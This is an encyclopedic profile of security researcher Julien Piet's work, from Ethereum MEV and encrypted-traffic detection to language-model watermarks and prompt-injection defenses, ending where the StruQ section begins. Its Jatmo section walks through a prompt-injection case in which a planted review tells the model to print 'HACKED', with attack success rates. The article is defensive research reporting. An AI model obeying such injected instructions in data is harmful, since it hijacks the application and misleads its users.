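# Julien Piet: from network security to language-model security at UC Berkeley

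## First publications and the study of Ethereum miners

Julien Piet is a computer security researcher who completed a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2026 and now works at Google. Piet studies the misuse of computer systems and ways to detect or prevent it. The early papers deal with malware tools, blockchains and encrypted network traffic; since late 2023, many have dealt with language models. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions contained in text that an application gives it as data. A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to make a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse.

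David Wagner and Vern Paxson advised Piet's doctorate, according to *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of that year's Berkeley theses. Paxson's list of former students, on a page at ICIR, names Google as Piet's current employer. Piet's earlier degrees and the year the doctorate began do not appear in either list or in the abstract of the dissertation, *AI-Assisted Signal Extraction and Misuse Detection in Internet Systems*.

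Julien Piet's publication list in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Julien Piet*) begins in 2018. *An In-Depth Study of Open-Source Command and Control Frameworks* (Piet, Anderson and McGrew, 2018) examines the software intruders use to direct machines they have broken into. The eight-page paper was presented that October at a malware conference on Nantucket, Massachusetts. Each compromised machine contacts a server, collects instructions and sends back results. The code of an open-source framework is public, so attackers can adopt it and defenders can read it. The next paper on the list appeared four years later, on a quite different subject.

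### How miners profit from the order of transactions

By March 2022 Piet was at Berkeley, working with Jaiden Fairoze, who also finished a doctorate there in 2026, and Nicholas Weaver, of Berkeley and the International Computer Science Institute. Their paper *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines* (2022) measured how much money Ethereum miners made by arranging other people's transactions to their own advantage.

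Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It grows in batches of transactions called blocks, each containing a digital fingerprint of the previous one. Until September 2022, miners produced these blocks by racing to solve a computational puzzle. About every 13 seconds, a winner added the next block and collected a fixed reward of 2 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) plus fees from the transactions in it. The winner also chose which pending transactions to include and in what order. Miners generally put the transactions with the highest fees first, but were not required to.

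The order of transactions in a block is worth money because of smart contracts, the programs that run on Ethereum. Some of them are exchanges that hold a stock of two currencies and set the price by formula, so each purchase makes the next one more expensive. Pending transactions wait in a public pool, the mempool, where anyone can read them and work out how they will affect prices. Miner extractable value (MEV) is the extra income from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order.

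Suppose one exchange gives 1,000 units of token A for 10 ETH, a second gives 500 units of token B for 1,000 of A, and a third pays 11 ETH for 500 of B. A bot that makes all three swaps in one transaction turns 10 ETH into 11, which is called arbitrage. The swaps move the three prices, so a second bot that tries the same circuit a moment later finds little profit left. The miner decides which bot goes first, so a bot might offer the miner 0.7 ETH of the profit to go first and keep 0.3.

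Arbitrage does no direct harm to other traders, but a sandwich makes its victim pay more than necessary. The bot detects a large pending purchase, buys the same token just before it, and sells just after, when the purchase has pushed up the price. The bot can also lose money. In one block that Piet and colleagues examined, a user wanted to spend 59.4 ETH on a token named LOOKS, and a bot first bought 34.7 ETH worth of it. That moved the price so far that the user's transaction failed, and the bot had to sell at a loss of 0.43 ETH. In backrunning, the bot trades only after the large transaction and exploits the price gap that the transaction created between exchanges.

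When a bot sends a transaction through the public mempool, rivals can see it and outbid the bot, or copy the transaction, substitute their own address and take the profit. Private relays are meant to prevent this. In Flashbots, the main one at the time, a trader sends the relay a bundle of transactions in a fixed order, together with a sealed bid. The relay checks the bundle and passes it to miners, and the rest of the network first sees it in the finished block. Flashbots aimed to keep bidding wars off the network and give everyone fair access to MEV. However, the relay and the miner can still read the bundle and could trade on what they learn. Thieves also use private transactions, as do mining pools, which pay their members this way to avoid fees, and programmers, who rescue money from faulty contracts before a thief notices the fault.

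### Finding the profits in finished blocks

Earlier researchers had mostly searched old blocks with a separate rule for each trick. Piet and colleagues wanted one method that would detect every trick, and they needed to know which transactions had been private.

They first modified a standard Ethereum node, the software that connects a computer to the network, to record every pending transaction it received. They counted a transaction as private if it later appeared in a block but was not in this record. Because no two nodes receive the same traffic, the team compared its node with three others around the world for 33 hours. Its node missed only 0.1% of the transactions the others received, a tolerable error given that private transactions made up 2.07% of the total.

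The program waited until a block had 30 confirmations, when its place in the chain was settled, then reran the block's transactions and extracted every transfer of money, including those hidden inside contracts. It marked the pairs of transfers that formed a swap on an exchange. It then built a graph of the block, with wallets and contracts as points and each transfer as an arrow labeled with a currency and an amount. In the arbitrage above, the arrows run from the bot to the first exchange (10 ETH) and back (1,000 A), to the second (1,000 A) and back (500 B), and to the third (500 B) and back (11 ETH).

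An MEV extraction, on the study's definition, is a closed loop of arrows that meets five conditions:

- The arrows follow the order in which the transfers took place.
- Each arrow either has the same currency as the one before it or forms a swap with it.
- The loop passes through at least two currencies.
- If one half of a swap is in the loop, so is the other half.
- The loop ends in the currency in which it began.

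The second condition excludes ordinary payments. People send one currency and receive another for many reasons, and only a recorded swap shows that they meant to trade. Because the graph covers a whole block, the same search also finds sandwich attacks, in which the purchase and sale are separate transactions.

Real loops do not always balance. In the paper's example, a trader swaps 100 units of currency D for 90 of L, and then 92 of L for 110 of D, ending up with 10 more D and 2 fewer L. Earlier studies often discarded such cases as ambiguous. The algorithm instead computes the largest amount that could have flowed round the entire loop. The 90 L from the first swap would fetch about 107.6 D at the second swap's rate, so the profit is about 7.6 D. The algorithm then removes the loop from the graph, leaves the swap of the surplus 2 L, and continues. Finally, it converts all profits to ETH,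 deducts the part of the fees that Ethereum destroys, and credits the miner with the remaining fees and any direct transfers.

### Who kept the money

The data cover 74,528 blocks from February 12 to February 24, 2022, with almost 13.9 million transactions. Piet and colleagues found 29,571 extractions, worth 2,159 ETH, or about $6.4 million at the time. They extrapolate this to nearly $200 million a year, which assumes those twelve days were typical.

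Most MEV came through private channels. The paper gives the private share as 87.6% in its abstract, 89.8% in its results and 91.5% in its conclusion, without explaining the differences. All three figures are far higher than the private share of transactions overall, which was 2.07%.

Miners took 65.9% of the profit, or 1,456 ETH. One sentence in the paper gives this as the total for a single week, but the figure makes sense only for the full period. Sandwich attacks brought in 63.2% of all profit, and miners kept 72.5% of that. They kept a little over half of the profit from backrunning and arbitrage. MEV supplied 9.2% of miners' income from fees and transfers. About 40% of the miners took no part in MEV, while the top five earned more from it than all the bots combined. Piet and colleagues concluded that Flashbots had not delivered the fair access it promised, except perhaps among the miners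 who cooperated with it.

It is harder to establish whether miners charged bots for good places or ran bots of their own. In one sandwich, the bot made 6 ETH and paid 5.92 of it to the miner, which would leave an independent trader with very little. The study classed an extraction as miner-driven if the miner received more than 95% of the profit, and on that basis most of the miners' MEV income came from bots they controlled. Piet and his colleagues admit that the classification is speculative, but support it by noting that 97% of miner-driven extractions used private transactions, against 79% of the rest. However, independent bots bidding against each other in a sealed auction could also give nearly all their profit to the miner, and they too would use private channels. The two-thirds figure does not depend on who ran the bots.

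That figure is, if anything, too low. A bot can pay a miner outside the blockchain, and a miner can leave profits in a bot's account, but the method credits neither to the miner. The total is also incomplete because the program skipped transactions it could not decode, and its strict conditions exclude any loop with a missing or out-of-order record. The team noticed no false positives (harmless activity flagged as MEV) but did not estimate how many extractions the detector missed.

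The size of these profits also mattered for Ethereum's security. In a time-bandit attack, a miner goes back to an earlier block, mines a replacement that captures the profit, and tries to extend this rival chain until other nodes accept it. The attack usually fails, and the miner loses the rewards of honest mining. An earlier mathematical model had shown that the attack is profitable on average for a miner with more than 10% of the network's computing power if the prize exceeds four times the normal block reward. Two mining pools were large enough, Ethermine with 35% and F2Pool with 14%, and four blocks during the twelve days offered a large enough prize. The team found no trace of an actual attack.

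### After mining: MEVade and encrypted transactions

Ethereum replaced miners with validators in September 2022. Validators each deposit at least 32 ETH as a stake, and the protocol picks one at random every 12 seconds to propose a block. Piet and colleagues had expected this to change who collects MEV without removing the opportunity, since the proposer would still control the order of transactions. Specialist builders now assemble the blocks that validators propose, under a design called proposer-builder separation that Flashbots developed. *The MEV Saga* (2023) argues that dominant builders could front-run users much as miners did.

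The 2022 study had sketched a remedy, which was to shuffle each block's transactions at random once the miner had committed to them. *MEVade* (Piet, Nair and Subramanian, 2023) developed this into two protocols, one for mining and one for staking, and added encryption. Users encrypt a transaction's recipient, content and value but leave the sender and fee readable, so that the block's builder can check that the transaction will pay its fee. The encrypted parts become readable only after the block's set of transactions is fixed, and a random number then determines the order in which they run. An attacker cannot see a victim in advance, and the three transactions in a sandwich attack fall into the right order only one time in six. Arbitrage remains possible, but validators have no better odds at it than anyone else.

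Nobody must be able to influence that random number. In the mining protocol, it comes from the solution to the block's puzzle. To choose between numbers, a miner would have to find several solutions before a competitor found one, which is very unlikely. Staking has no puzzle, so the number comes from signatures inside the encrypted transactions and stays unpredictable as long as at least two of the senders are not conspiring. To decrypt a transaction in the mining protocol, the sender publishes a key once the transaction is in a block, and so has to stay online until then. In the staking protocol, a committee holds shares of a key, and a set number of members must cooperate to use it. The sender and fee remain visible, which is a weakness. Kavousi, Le and colleagues, who later combined encryption with a random order in *BlindPerm*, describe such metadata leaks as a general fault of encrypted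 mempools.

Committees rely on threshold encryption, and in its ordinary form every member must broadcast a separate share for every transaction. A committee of 128 would need to broadcast 65,536 shares within seconds for a block of 512 transactions. *Mempool Privacy via Batched Threshold Encryption* (2024), which Piet co-wrote with Choudhuri, Garg and others, reduced this to a single 80-byte message from each member, regardless of block size.

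The method uses the fact that B + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree B. Each encrypted transaction includes a random point (x, y) and can be decrypted only with a proof that a particular polynomial p passes through that point. Once a block of B transactions is final, the committee uses its secret key to find the polynomial p that passes through all B of their points and one secret point built into the public key. The committee then publishes p(0), which gives everyone the B + 1 points needed to reconstruct p and decrypt the whole block. A transaction left out of the block stays secret because its point almost certainly does not lie on the curve.

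Choudhuri and colleagues also described an attack on earlier encrypted mempools. An attacker who receives a user's encrypted transaction can build a related one, get it into a block, and use its decryption to learn the contents of the original while the original is still pending. The new scheme prevents this by requiring senders to prove that they know the secret numbers used in the encryption, which the attacker does not have.

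Speed is more of a concern. According to the abstract, for a block of about 500 transactions, each committee member needs close to 2.8 seconds to compute its message, and decrypting the whole block takes up to 3.5 seconds on a single processor thread. The paper's list of contributions gives the first figure in milliseconds instead of seconds. If seconds is correct, the two steps together could take about half of Ethereum's 12-second slot, although using several threads would shorten this. The initial setup takes roughly 100 times as much work as in older schemes, and the committee must repeat part of it for every epoch, a fixed stretch of blocks. *Practical Mempool Privacy via One-time Setup Batched Threshold Encryption* (2025), a follow-up by Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues without Piet, removed the repeated setup while less than doubling the overhead in the worst case.

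## Reading encrypted network traffic: GGFAST and the detection of SSH impostors

Encrypted internet traffic still leaks information, much as an encrypted Ethereum transaction still shows its sender and fee. Encryption hides what a message contains, but anyone watching the connection can record traffic metadata, which includes the size, timing and direction of each packet. A steady stream of large packets toward a user suggests a download or a video, while small packets going back and forth a few times a second suggest that someone is typing.

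Piet published two papers on encrypted network traffic in 2023. One presents GGFAST, which sorts connections by the kind of activity they carry, and the other describes an attempt to recognize people by their typing. Paxson co-wrote both papers, which list him and Piet as affiliated with both UC Berkeley and Corelight, a network security company in San Francisco. Corelight includes the papers among its research. Piet's dissertation, *AI-Assisted Signal Extraction and Misuse Detection in Internet Systems*, later used GGFAST as an example of obtaining useful signals and the typing paper as an example of detecting misuse with them.

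### How GGFAST learns patterns

A security team can train a program on labeled examples to recognize which encrypted connections carry remote logins or web traffic. But someone must first choose which features of the traffic to examine, and each new task may need different ones. Piet, Paxson and Dubem Nwoji of Corelight automated that choice. Their abstract in the ACM SIGCOMM 2023 conference program describes a system that uses only the sizes, directions and order of packets, and so works whether or not the content is encrypted.

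GGFAST first reduces each connection, or flow, to a list of message lengths. For example, if the client sends 48 bytes during a login, the server answers with 112, and the client then sends 64, the sequence can be written as +48, −112, +64, with plus for the client and minus for the server. GGFAST searches labeled flows for short sequences, called snippets, that strongly indicate one category of activity. If +48, −112, +64 occurs in nearly every login with a password and hardly ever in logins with a cryptographic key, it is a good snippet for recognizing password logins. To classify a new flow, GGFAST checks which snippets are present and which are absent.

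Such a classifier is interpretable because an analyst who doubts a result can check the snippets behind it against the steps of the protocol. Searching for short, fixed patterns also takes little computation.

The team built classifiers for several tasks without adjusting the system to any of them, and describes the results as highly accurate. The tasks were identifying the protocol a flow uses, detecting DNS-over-HTTPS, and determining how a user had logged in over SSH or RDP. DNS-over-HTTPS looks up internet addresses through an encrypted connection that resembles ordinary web browsing, and RDP is a protocol for controlling another computer's desktop.

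GGFAST can also find an activity inside an encrypted tunnel, where one connection carries another. Encryption changes message lengths according to fixed rules that depend on the cipher. GGFAST uses those rules to convert a classifier for ordinary traffic into one that recognizes the same activity within SSH or TLS, the encryption that websites use.

Corelight has held a patent on the idea since October 2022. In the patent, Piet (2022), the only inventor listed, describes the same snippets. The company also sells software for similar tasks. Its *Encrypted Traffic and C2 Collection Detections and Inferences* lists packages that detect DNS-over-HTTPS, infer how RDP users log in, and distinguish typing from file transfers in SSH.

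In *FastFlow*, Babaria, Lyu and colleagues (2025) count GGFAST among the state-of-the-art methods but object that it always examines the first 50 packets of a flow, even though some flows need fewer. Networks also lose and resend packets, which can break up the sequences GGFAST looks for. The FastFlow system decides how many packets it needs for each flow, and on a campus network it needed an average of 8.37 to identify the type of application.

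On three public datasets, FastFlow was more than 98% accurate on simple tasks and more than 86% accurate on complex ones. Babaria and colleagues rate this above earlier methods, though they were testing their own system. They do credit GGFAST with detecting flows of unknown types, which several other methods cannot do.

High scores on a single dataset can also mislead. *ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers of encrypted traffic sometimes rely on accidents of data collection. Training that discouraged such shortcuts made the classifiers up to three times better at handling traffic from new settings. Similarly, a program meant to recognize a person's typing could instead recognize the person's laptop.

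### Why typing shows through encryption

SSH (Secure Shell) lets a user log in to a remote computer and type commands over an encrypted connection. A thief with the user's password or key can do the same. Many sites also require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, but a thief can steal the phone too. In *Network Detection of Interactive SSH Impostors Using Deep Learning* (2023), Piet, Sharma and Piet's two advisors, Paxson and Wagner, looked for signs of the theft in how the intruder types.

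When a user types in an SSH session, their computer sends each keystroke to the server immediately, and the server normally sends back the character to display. If the computer waited for a complete line, the user would see nothing until pressing Enter, and a text editor could not respond to single keys. Because each keystroke travels in its own packet, an observer who cannot read the letters can still measure the time between packets.

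A 2001 paper by Dawn Song, Wagner and Xuqing Tian had already shown that the timing of SSH packets reveals information about passwords. Other researchers had tried to identify SSH users by their timing, but their studies covered only 4 to 20 people and had limited accuracy. Most research on recognizing typists used more information, including which keys people pressed and for how long. Collecting that information requires a site to install software that records every key, which is intrusive and hard to deploy.

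Aashish Sharma works at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose security team records the traffic that crosses the laboratory's internet border. The study used recordings from August 2016 to December 2022, with little data for some months. This period is given as five years in the paper's abstract and six in later sections. The recordings contained about 115 million SSH connections, most of them short and automated. The researchers kept connections that lasted at least five seconds, included at least ten exchanges in which the server echoed a packet, and ran at a speed a human typist could reach. That left 632,000 sessions by 3,900 users. The username for each session came from server logs.

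To keep the model from learning shortcuts, the team withheld internet addresses, software versions and the time of day. An intruder who had taken over the user's own computer would match the user on the first two. The model received only the approximate lengths of the client's packets and the time gaps between them. Most of the information was in the timing, since accuracy fell by about five percentage points without the lengths, and lengths alone were not enough to train a working model.

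### Comparing a session with a user's habits

The detector takes a username and up to the first 512 keystroke packets of a session, and estimates whether that user is typing. It uses a transformer, a neural network that weighs each item in a sequence against all the others. During training, the model learns 32 numbers for each user that represent how that person types. It attaches these numbers to every packet in the session, so that each comparison between packets takes the supposed user into account. The detector outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the site chooses the cutoff for raising an alarm.

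Raw time gaps are poor input for such a model because their distribution is very uneven. The team wanted to sort them into bins such as "short gap" and "long gap". Since nobody knew where the boundaries between bins should be, the model had to learn them.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each adjustable number would affect the error, then shifts the number in the direction that reduces it. This method can't adjust the boundaries of ordinary bins. If a bin ends at 3 milliseconds, a gap of 2 milliseconds falls inside it, and still does if the boundary moves to 3.01. The error stays the same, so the calculation gives no direction in which to move the boundary.

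Piet and colleagues replaced the sharp boundaries with smooth curves. The degree to which a gap *x* belongs to bin *i* is

*f*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − *μ*ᵢ)² / 2*σ*ᵢ²)

where *μ*ᵢ is the center of the bin and *σ*ᵢ sets its width. The value is 1 at the center, about 0.61 at a distance of *σ*ᵢ, and close to 0 far away. In slides for the conference talk, Piet, Sharma and colleagues, in *Network Detection of Interactive SSH Imposters Using Deep Learning*, give the example of a 2-millisecond gap that belongs to the lowest of three bins with a value of 0.77 and to the other two with values near 0. A small change in a bin's center or width now changes the output slightly, so gradient descent can adjust it.

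Left to themselves, the bins sometimes overlapped heavily or left gaps between them. The team therefore tied each center to the one before it:

*μ*ᵢ₊₁ = *μ*ᵢ + *s* × *σ*ᵢ

The first center is at zero, and the model learns the spacing *s* along with the widths. The main model used 12 sets of 8 bins for the time gaps and another 12 sets for the lengths, and also kept the raw values. This "partition layer" raised accuracy by 2 to 3%. Without the rule linking the centers, training with many users sometimes failed altogether.

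### What the detector caught

A false positive here is a genuine user whom the detector mistakes for an impostor, and a false negative is an attack it misses.

The recordings contained no known intrusions, so Piet and colleagues simulated them by pairing one user's session with another user's name. They trained the main models on three months of traffic and tested them on the fourth, November 2016. To check whether a model could detect impostors who were not in its training data, they trained one on 90% of the users and used the remaining 10% as impostors, which reduced accuracy by only 0.5%.

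These impostors were laboratory users doing their normal work. A real intruder exploring an unfamiliar machine might type quite differently, and the study does not show whether that would make detection easier or harder.

The results depended on how much typing the team required from a user before including that person:

| Keystrokes required | Users covered | Impostors missed | Genuine sessions flagged | False alarms a day |
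|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,360 | 66 | 0.8% | 7.1% | 8 |
| 10,240 | 103 | 1.3% | 9.0% | – |
| 5,120 | 183 | 2.0% | 8.7% | 17 |
| 2,560 | 275 | 2.8% | 12.0% | – |
| 1,024 | 444 | 6.0% | 11.5% | 29 |

The daily counts come from the slides and the other columns from the paper. For the top and bottom rows, the paper gives about 9 and 30 alarms a day, matching the slides apart from rounding. It gives no daily count for the 183 users in the middle row. The figure of 17 appears in the paper, but for a separate test in which the detector missed 5% of impostors. The paper also equates 5,120 keystrokes with an hour of typing at one point, while the slides give 19 minutes, which fits the average speed of 4.5 characters a second in the paper's data.

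With 183 users, the new model's average accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 92.1% and 88.8% for two existing neural networks that the team adapted to the task. The new model could check more than 150 sessions a second on a computer costing under $1,500. Its accuracy was 87% with only 8 keystrokes and changed little after about 70, which took 30 seconds in the median session.

False alarms were concentrated among a few users. In the test with 183 users, the median user had a false positive rate of 0.5%. A quarter of users had no false alarms, while the worst quarter had rates of 8.5% or more. Some of the users with the highest rates had apparently switched to a new computer or let someone else use their account.

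The team then examined 100 days of traffic from 2001, when the laboratory's users still logged in without encryption, so the recordings show what they typed. One person whom the model wrongly flagged had gone from reading email to programming. Another had moved to a faster connection, on which the server's replies took 20 milliseconds instead of about 150, and may have stopped waiting for letters to appear before typing more. Other alarms came from sessions in which people used little besides the arrow keys.

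People's habits also change over time. A model trained once stayed above 80% accuracy for nine months. It kept catching impostors for years, but it flagged more and more genuine users, so the team recommends retraining every month or so.

### Living with the alarms

In a test covering 2022, Piet and colleagues retrained the model monthly for 200 users. At the standard cutoff, it caught 97% of the simulated impostors and raised 23 false alarms a day. With a stricter cutoff, it still caught 95% and raised 17 false alarms a day.

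Seventeen alarms a day among 200 users is an average of one per user every 12 days, though most users would see fewer and a handful would see many more. The detector flagged 8.7% of genuine sessions, which implies about 195 genuine sessions a day. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need nearly three hours a day.

Almost all of that effort would go to innocent people. If one impostor session occurred each month, the detector would raise more than 500 false alarms for every true one. This is the base-rate problem, in which even a small error rate among ordinary events produces far more false alarms than true ones because attacks are rare. The laboratory's nine security experts were confident that the recordings contained no stolen accounts, so a site like this might go years without a true alarm. Tightening the cutoff further would miss more impostors. For the 183-user model,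 a setting that produced one false alarm a day caught only a third of them.

The team mainly proposes automating the first step, so that analysts don't have to handle it. The system could prompt the user to log in again with a second factor and cut the connection if nobody responds promptly. Seventeen such prompts a day among 200 people would be a minor nuisance. A thief who also has the victim's phone could respond to the prompt, so the paper suggests a voice call for such cases.

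Another option is to report each user at most once a day, which reduces the 17 alarms to 11. A site could also ignore a user's alarms after several confirmed false ones, until the next retraining. An intruder in full control of the user's computer could exploit this by distorting the user's own typing until the site began ignoring that user's alarms.

### Who is covered, and who can be identified

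Most users in the recordings typed too little for the detector to learn their habits well. Over the whole period, 37% never reached 1,024 keystrokes. In the three months behind the main results, half of the users fell short of that minimum. The 444 who met it therefore came from about 890 users, and the 183 users of the middle model were about a fifth of that total. The other users could still serve as examples of impostors in training, but the detector would miss an intruder in one of their accounts.

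Piet and colleagues reply that the recordings include only traffic crossing the laboratory's border, and that a site could learn much faster from its internal traffic. Until the site has enough data on a user, it could require an additional login check. Shared accounts are a harder problem because more than one person types on them. The detector's highest miss rate was for root, the account with full control of a machine.

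An intruder who knows about the detector could record a genuine session and send packets with the same timing, although this may fail when the intruder has to wait for the server. In earlier research, programs that imitate a person's typing only doubled the chance of escaping detection. An intruder who controls the user's computer could also wait until the user has logged in and typed for a while, and then take over. The detector would miss this because it checks only the start of a session. The team proposes checking throughout the session but did not test this.

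A more basic difficulty is that OpenSSH, the program behind 90% of the sessions, added a feature in October 2023 that by default sends keystrokes at fixed intervals and mixes in fake ones. The feature is meant to hide typing rhythm from observers, so it could also hide it from a detector on the network.

The laboratory's users have had to consent to network monitoring since the 1990s, and its IT policy team approved the study. To protect privacy, the researchers did their main analysis on recordings with the content removed and usernames and addresses replaced by tokens. When investigating errors required the original recordings, only laboratory staff and affiliates bound by confidentiality agreements worked with them.

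Consent matters here because typing rhythm can identify people as well as protect them. The team also trained a model to identify the user behind an unlabeled session. It chose correctly among 183 people 78% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing, and 40 keystrokes were enough for more than 75% accuracy. The model kept mistaking two little-used accounts for a third, busier one, and the researchers found that all three belonged to the same person.

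## The turn to language models: watermarks and defenses against prompt injection, 2023 to 2024

Piet's first two preprints about language models date from December 2023, according to dblp, a few months after the papers on encrypted traffic came out. One compares methods of watermarking text, and the other proposes a defense against prompt injection. A preprint from February 2023 dealt with attacks on machine-learning systems other than language models.

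Spammers disguise spam as ordinary email, but nobody does the reverse. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) uses this one-sidedness to build classifiers with a mathematical guarantee. When such a classifier labels a file as malware, a short calculation gives a distance, and no change to the file smaller than that distance can switch the label to "harmless." Samuel Pfrommer and Brendon Anderson shared first authorship, and their co-authors were Piet and Somayeh Sojoudi, also at Berkeley.

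The classifier computes a score, and a positive score means malware. The score is a convex function, so its graph never dips below any of its tangent lines. If the score is 6 and the slope at that point is 2, the score cannot reach zero within a distance of 3. The general formula for an input *x* is

*r*(*x*) = *g*(φ(*x*)) / (Lip(φ) × ‖∇*g*(φ(*x*))‖)

where *g* is the score, φ is a simple transformation of the input, Lip(φ) is the most that φ can stretch distances, and ‖∇*g*‖ is the steepness of the score. In tests on malware and on three sets of images, the guaranteed distances were competitive with those of the best existing methods and took far less computation.

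Such a guarantee covers only small changes, but whoever writes a web page can add whole paragraphs of instructions for a language model to read. The language-model defenses Piet later worked on are supported by tests rather than proofs.

Two other Berkeley researchers, Chawin Sitawarin and Sizhe Chen, were regular co-authors in this period. Sitawarin was second author of the watermarking paper and worked on both of the prompt-injection defenses described below. He had moved to Google DeepMind by 2025. Chen came from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and is a doctoral student of Wagner's, according to his profile on NVIDIA's research site. He helped with the first defense, was first author of the second, and has led the later work based on it.

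### Watermarks and harmful requests

A text watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in a model's choice of words. Readers shouldn't notice it, but anyone with the secret key can test for it, for example to check whether a model wrote a student's essay. By late 2023 researchers had proposed several methods but disagreed about whether any was practical. In *Mark My Words* (2023), Piet, Sitawarin, Vivian Fang, Norman Mu and Wagner built a benchmark to compare the methods.

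A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a higher score makes a token more likely. In a method by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the key and the preceding tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, the "green list," and the program adds a small bonus to the scores of green tokens. A detector with the same key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. In 60 tokens of human writing, about 30 would be green by chance, and 39 or more would be green less than 2% of the time.

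The benchmark has a model write 296 book reports, short stories and fake news articles. A second language model rates their quality, which shows whether the watermark has made the writing worse. The benchmark then measures how many tokens the detector needs to recognize the watermark in a typical text, with the false-alarm rate on unmarked texts set at 2%. To measure resistance to removal, it alters the texts by swapping words, substituting synonyms, adding typos, or translating them into another language and back. A watermark scores well if it disappears only when the alterations have also spoiled the text.

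The team tested more than 1,200 combinations of methods and settings. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method did best at the settings people normally use. With Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, the detector needed only 50 to 60 tokens, about 40 words, and quality fell by no more than 1%. Piet and colleagues concluded that the method was ready for use on ordinary prose.

This result challenged the common goal of making marked output indistinguishable from unmarked output to anyone without the key. Some methods come with a proof that they achieve this. The green-list method doesn't, since it favors some tokens, yet its watermark was easier to detect with the key and did no noticeable harm to prose. It did harm computer code, where one wrong token can break a program. The model's programs passed 17.5% of a set of coding tests without a watermark and 11% with the green-list watermark, and the detector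 recognized only 40% of the watermarked programs.

Two of the benchmark's choices make watermarks look stronger than they would be in many real disputes. It allows a 2% false alarm rate, so a teacher checking 500 honest essays would wrongly suspect about ten students, and a stricter threshold would require longer texts. The score for resistance to removal also leaves out paraphrasing by another language model, because a good paraphrasing model may be costly or may add its own watermark. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 paraphrasing removed the best method's watermark about half the time according to the paper's introduction, and at least 60% of the time according to its results.

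Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, looked for misuse in the user's request instead of the model's output. A model that answers a harmful request has often come close to refusing, giving "Sorry" and "Cannot" higher scores as the first word of its reply than it would for a harmless request. The team trained a simple classifier on these first-word scores, which the model computes anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. On one dataset, it detected 42.5% of harmful prompts while flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. At the same false positive rate, LlamaGuard, a separate model built for the purpose, detected 5.3%. On an easier dataset, OpenAI's moderation service did about as well as the new method.

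### Jatmo: one model for one task

A prompt injection usually comes from whoever wrote the text the model is processing, not from the user. In *Jatmo* (2023), short for "jack of all trades, master of one," Piet and colleagues described what they believed was the first effective defense against these attacks. Piet shared first authorship with Maha Alrashed of King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia.

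An application normally joins its own instruction *P* and some outside data *D* into one text and sends it to a general-purpose model *M*, which returns *M*(*P* + *D*). Piet and colleagues argued that prompt injection works because the instruction and the data arrive through the same channel and *M* has learned to follow instructions wherever they occur. Models learn this during instruction tuning, a stage that follows the basic training on large amounts of text. A base model has not gone through this stage and can only continue a text. Jatmo fine-tunes a base model (trains it further on a small set of examples) to do a single task. The resulting model *F* receives only the data and returns *F*(*D*).

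Suppose a shopping site wants a one-paragraph summary of each product's customer reviews. The developer collects sets of real reviews and sends them to a "teacher," GPT-3.5-Turbo, with an instruction to summarize them. The teacher is itself vulnerable to prompt injection, but this does no harm if the developer gives it only trustworthy reviews. The developer then fine-tunes a base model on about 400 pairs, each containing a set of reviews and the teacher's summary but not the instruction to summarize. The site then sends new reviews to the fine-tuned model, which returns summaries.

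Suppose an attacker posts a review that contains a fake summary, then says the task has changed and tells the model to print only the word "HACKED." GPT-3.5-Turbo prints it. A competitor could use the same trick to make the summary describe the product as terrible. The fine-tuned model has learned only to turn reviews into summaries, so it nearly always summarizes the reviews that include the attack as well.

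A developer without a dataset can use GPT-4 to generate one. When GPT-4 had one real example to imitate and generated 800 training inputs, the fine-tuned models reached 96% of the teacher model's quality. Without a real example, they did equally well at translating and at summarizing reviews but worse on news, because the generated articles did not resemble real ones closely enough.

The team tested seven tasks with 13 attacks on each. Ten attacks came from a public prompt-hacking competition, and the team wrote the other three for the task. They placed each attack at the start, in the middle and at the end of the data. The table gives the success rate of the best attack at each position against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the highest rate at any position against Jatmo.

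| Task | Jatmo's quality compared with GPT-3.5-Turbo | Attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo (start / middle / end) | Attacks on Jatmo (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing code | 2% lower | 98% / 12% / 96% | 0% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 2% lower | 100% / 89% / 99% | 0% |
| Summarizing product reviews | Same | 98% / 93% / 100% | 2% |
| Translating English to French | 1% lower | 100% / 52% / 100% | 0% |
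| Summarizing news | Same | 99% / 71% / 100% | 1% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Same | 89% / 84% / 85% | 0% |
| Rating the similarity of two sentences | 1% lower | 99% / – / 100% | 0% |

On average, the best attacks succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and less than 0.5% of the time against Jatmo. An attack counted as successful only if the model printed "HACKED" and nothing else. The researchers read the results of 3,900 attacks on the news model and found four partial successes, such as a reply that printed "HACKED" and then summarized the article.

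These figures show that attacks which work on an ordinary model rarely work on Jatmo. They are weaker evidence of how Jatmo would hold up against an attacker who studies it, because the team chose the ten competition attacks for their success against GPT-3.5-Turbo and ran no automated search for wording that would fool the fine-tuned models.

Jatmo's main limitation is that every instruction needs its own model, so an application with 20 instructions would need 20 rounds of fine-tuning. The method does not work for chatbots, whose users ask something new each time. Developers also need access to base models, and according to the paper, companies were increasingly offering only instruction-tuned ones. Once trained, a Jatmo model runs at normal speed and can be smaller and cheaper than a general one.

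### StruQ: separate channels for instructions and data

Two months later, in February 2024, Chen, Piet, Sitawarin and Wagner (2024) proposed a defense that keeps a single general-purpose model. Their paper, *StruQ*, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

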